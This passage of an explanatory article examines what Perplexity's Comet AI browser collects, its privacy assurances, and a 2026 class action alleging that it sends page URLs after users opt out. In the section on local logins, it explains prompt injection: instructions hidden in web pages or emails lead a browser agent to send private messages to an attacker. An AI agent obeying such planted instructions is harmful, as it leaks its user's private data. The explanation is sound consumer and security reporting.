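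These choices depend largely on who the customers are. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying when The Media Leader compared the companies. Claire Holubowskyj, an analyst at Enders Analysis, told the publication that selling expensive subscriptions to businesses is the clearest route to profit, but that it will work for only a handful of AI products. She said most people will never move up to the higher-priced plans. Perplexity is betting that it can be one of those few products. If professionals don't subscribe, or device makers stop paying for everyone else, it will have to reconsider ads.

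## What does Comet collect, and do the privacy assurances hold?

Comet can see far more of its users' lives than Perplexity's answer engine can, and the more Perplexity knows about its users, the better it could personalize ads if it ever returns to advertising. Perplexity says that what Comet sees stays on the user's device unless the Assistant needs it. On November 27, 2026, two Comet users sued the company, alleging that the browser sent it the address of every page they visited, even after they had turned off a setting to prevent this.

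### What leaves the device, and what Perplexity keeps

Every browser displays web pages, keeps a history of them and stores passwords and cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. All of this data can stay on the user's computer. But Comet's Assistant also has to process what is on the screen, and the AI models it uses for this run on Perplexity's servers.

In Bankless' *Perplexity CEO's All-In Gamble to Take Down Google* (2025), Srinivas said Comet could draw on browsing history, other tabs (including previously open ones), Gmail, Google Calendar and Slack. He said that when he showed Comet to the investor Marc Andreessen, Andreessen wanted it to go through 100 posts on X and use his browsing history to pick the 20 most relevant.

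When someone opens an airline's booking page in Comet, the page, its entry in the browsing history and the airline's cookie can all stay on the laptop. If the person then asks the Assistant whether they can change the flight, Comet sends the open tab and any relevant browsing history to Perplexity, according to *Perplexity launches Privacy Snapshot for Comet AI browser*. Perplexity could discard this information after answering. If it keeps it and links it to the same person, the trip can become part of a user profile.

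Perplexity's privacy policy does not clearly distinguish between storing data on a device and sending it to the company. *Comet Local Data Storage*, from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, quotes a clause saying that Comet is designed to "collect and store certain information locally on your system". Under that wording, Comet can "collect" a person's history without Perplexity receiving any of it. According to ConductAtlas, the company added an explicit disclosure in July 2026 that Comet collects browsing history, local data and usage patterns.

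According to a summary by Cape (2026), a mobile carrier that markets itself on privacy, Comet may collect page addresses and contents, searches, downloads and cookies, depending on the settings. It doesn't collect these in Incognito mode, but it still collects some technical data, such as the IP address. If a user turns on syncing between devices, Comet can also collect saved passwords, bookmarks and payment methods. Syncing is therefore an important exception to the idea that passwords never leave the device, though whether Perplexity could read them would depend on how it encrypts them.

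Perplexity keeps some of the data it receives. According to Martisiute's *Perplexity Privacy Settings Guide* (July 2026), it collects consumers' questions, answers and account data by default and trains its models on consumers' data unless they turn the training off. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, lists Comet as having memory. Businesses get different terms. Terms.Law advises professionals to decide on a policy before putting a synced, history-recording browser on machines used for client work.

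In November 2025 Perplexity added Privacy Snapshot, a panel on Comet's homepage that brings the privacy settings together. Users can block the Assistant on particular sites or stop it from taking actions on the web, as TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot* explains. These controls limit what the Assistant does, but not necessarily what the rest of the browser sends.

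ConductAtlas found that on July 23, 2026, Perplexity added to the policy a statement that it does not sell personal data or send users' queries, prompts or conversations to advertisers. Perplexity had removed the statement by August 15, but ConductAtlas says the substantive protections remain elsewhere in the policy, so the removal is weak evidence of any change in practice. The statement did not rule out the personalized ads that Srinivas had suggested in April 2025.

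### What local logins protect

After Comet came out in July 2025, Srinivas defended its design mainly on the grounds that people stay logged in to their accounts on their own computers. He described OpenAI's Operator as running a browser on OpenAI's servers, where users log in to give the agent access to their accounts. He told Heath that this was riskier than Comet's approach. He also said the local design was faster, and that Comet could do in under a minute what might take ChatGPT's agent 11 minutes.

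The security benefit is real because a thief who broke into Perplexity's servers would not find browsers there logged in to customers' banks. Users can also watch the agent work in their own browser and take over if it goes wrong, which Srinivas presented to Heath as a reason to trust the agent.

But local logins do little to keep the contents of an account private. If someone asks the Assistant to summarize an email from a doctor, its contents go to Perplexity even though the password stays on the laptop. Srinivas told Bankless, "Everything's stored locally. All your content is local." He had just explained that Comet uses servers for the models' reasoning, and he was contrasting Comet with an agent that runs entirely on a server, but many listeners would take him to mean that their content never leaves their computer. He was more careful with Heath, arguing that the most capable models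 have to run on servers and that this can still be private.

Local logins also leave the user exposed to an agent that someone else has tricked. Educated Guesswork, a blog about internet technology, explains that a browser agent acts as the user, clicking links and filling in forms as the user would. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. gend.co's *Perplexity Comet Security* describes the danger that the agent might copy private messages from an open email account and send them to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need the password to do this. Srinivas acknowledged the problem to Bankless while discussing advertisers who might try to influence agents. He imagined protecting the user's instructions from tampering, then said this would not work yet because "You can do prompt injection to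 anything."

Srinivas also assured Heath that the agent accesses personal data only when a prompt calls for it. This limits the agent's access as long as it runs only when prompted. In the same interview, he said he wanted Comet to become more like an operating system, with tasks running all the time and some starting without a prompt. An agent that prepares someone for a meeting without a prompt would have to read their calendar first, so Perplexity would need a new rule for when the agent can access personal data.

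### What the lawsuit alleges

*Libiran v. Perplexity AI*, filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California as case 3:26-cv-14933, concerns data that Comet allegedly sends when nobody has asked the Assistant for anything. The plaintiffs are Sean Libiran and Megan Martin, two Californians who installed Comet in early 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026) gives a detailed account of their complaint. No court has tested the claims, which describe the following sequence:

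1. The user opens Comet. A built-in extension, which the plaintiffs call the Orchestrator, starts running and watches the active tab.
2. The user goes to a new page. The Orchestrator passes the page's address to a second built-in extension, the Sidecar.
3. The Sidecar sends the full URL to a Perplexity service that suggests prompts. The request also carries a "device-id" and a "visitor-id", both assigned by Perplexity.
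4. The same thing happens on every new page until the user starts a conversation with the Assistant in that tab. The requests from that tab then stop.

A full URL is the complete address of a page, and it often includes what the user typed to get there. Suppose someone searches the website of an invented clinic and lands on this page:

`valleyclinic.example/fresno/search?q=missed+period+on+lithium&from=insurer-email`

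The site's name would reveal only an interest in a clinic, but the full URL suggests that a person near Fresno may be pregnant, takes a drug mostly prescribed for bipolar disorder, and followed a link from their insurer. If the same device is then used to visit a divorce lawyer's site, Perplexity could use the identifiers to connect the two visits without knowing the person's name.

Some addresses reveal less. The address of an online banking page, for example, usually identifies the bank but not the balance. Others are more dangerous, since anyone who has a private link to a shared document may be able to open the document. Chen (2026) covered the case for Engadget on November 30 in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, which Slashdot excerpted under the same title. Chen warned that full addresses can contain passwords and account numbers as well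 as searches.

Libiran says he used Comet for online banking and to research symptoms and medications. Martin says she used it to find her way through the child welfare system and to research child custody proceedings. Both say they had turned off the relevant setting and never opened the Assistant while doing these things.

The setting that the plaintiffs call the Browsing History Access Setting is on by default. Comet labels it "Comet Assistant", according to Faisal (2026), in *Perplexity Sued Over Comet Browser 'Sending Browsing History' After Users Opted Out*. The accompanying text says it lets the browser "access your browser history" and visit and use websites. Below this text, Perplexity assures users that "Comet sends data to Perplexity only when necessary to complete your request". The plaintiffs call the switch "worse than offering no privacy at all" because, they say, it misled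 users into thinking that Comet kept their browsing history private.

Perplexity could answer that the setting controls only what the Assistant may do, and that suggesting prompts is a separate feature. The label gives that argument some support, but the mention of browser history weakens it. The assurance that data is sent only when necessary is a bigger problem for the company, because a user who merely opens a page has not asked Perplexity for anything. If the allegations are true, that assurance is false whether the setting is on or off. The proposed class includes only people who turned the setting off, but the assurance also applied to everyone who never changed it.

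The apparent purpose, according to the complaint, was to prepare suggestions such as "Summarize this article" for the Assistant's side panel. The pattern of requests fits this, since opening suggestions are less useful once a conversation has begun in a tab. The plaintiffs argue that this doesn't justify sending addresses while the panel is closed and no suggestion could appear. Comet could wait until the user opens the panel, or offer a generic suggestion without sending the address. The likely reason for sending it early is that the suggestions would then be ready when the panel opened.

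Bot Mutiny's account doesn't mention advertising or what Srinivas told TBPN about user profiles, so it gives no reason to think that the plaintiffs accuse Perplexity of using the addresses for ads. Perplexity had already stopped selling ads when the plaintiffs installed Comet.

The suit accuses Perplexity of violating federal wiretap law and several California privacy laws. The plaintiffs want the court to stop the transmissions, order Perplexity to delete the data and award damages, including $5,000 per violation for Californians under one of the state laws. Perplexity had not publicly responded by November 29, according to Faisal.

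### How strong is the evidence?

One outside test supports the central allegation. The tester used Proxyman, a program that shows what a computer sends over encrypted connections. They cleared Comet's browsing data, turned off every switch in its privacy and security settings, disabled the Assistant and typed the address of their own website. Comet sent that address to the Perplexity suggestion service that the plaintiffs name. The tester first saw this in an earlier version of Comet and reproduced it in June 2026, months after Perplexity introduced Privacy Snapshot.

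The tester may not be neutral, because he or she had argued with Perplexity's lawyers over credit for ad-blocking code from Brave, a rival browser. But anyone with the program can easily repeat the test. A larger limitation is that the test used a plain homepage address with no search terms. It shows that Comet sent the page's address, probably in full, but someone would need to repeat it with an address like the clinic's to confirm that Comet sends searches too. That difference could also matter in court, because wiretap law protects the contents of communications, and a search is more clearly content than a site's name.

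Neither the test nor the complaint shows what Perplexity does with the addresses. Software that records traffic leaving a laptop can't reveal whether the server deletes an address within a second or keeps it for years. Perplexity could use the identifiers to build a profile, but companies also attach identifiers to requests for ordinary reasons such as preventing abuse. To find out, the plaintiffs would need Perplexity's server logs and internal documents, which they could seek if the case reaches discovery.

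The complaint includes no independent test results and does not specify which versions of Comet it covers, according to Bot Mutiny. Perplexity may have changed the browser since June.

### The earlier suit over Perplexity's website

A separate proposed class action against Perplexity, Meta and Google, filed in San Francisco on March 31, 2026, does involve advertising, but it concerns Perplexity's website. The complaint alleges that trackers on the site gave Meta and Google access to people's conversations with the answer engine, which the two companies could use to target ads, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026).

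The trackers allegedly captured the opening prompt of each conversation, any suggested follow-up question the user clicked, and the email address given at sign-up. PPC Land's *Lawsuit claims Perplexity shared AI chat data with Google and Meta secretly* reports that they allegedly did so even in the site's Incognito mode. For people without a subscription, a conversation's URL contained the first prompt and a link through which others could read the rest. Tom's Guide's *Perplexity's 'incognito mode' is a sham, lawsuit alleges* quotes the complaint's example of a user who asks, "What is the best treatment for liver cancer?"

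If true, those claims would be hard to reconcile with Perplexity's assurance, when it launched ads in 2024, that it had no plans to share personal information with advertisers. Meta and Google would have received the data through trackers on the site, whether or not Perplexity sold ads of its own. Perplexity's communications chief said the company had not been served with the suit and could not verify that it existed, according to Particle.news' *Perplexity Faces Class Action Alleging It Sent User Chats*. In *Libiran*, by contrast, the addresses allegedly go to Perplexity itself.
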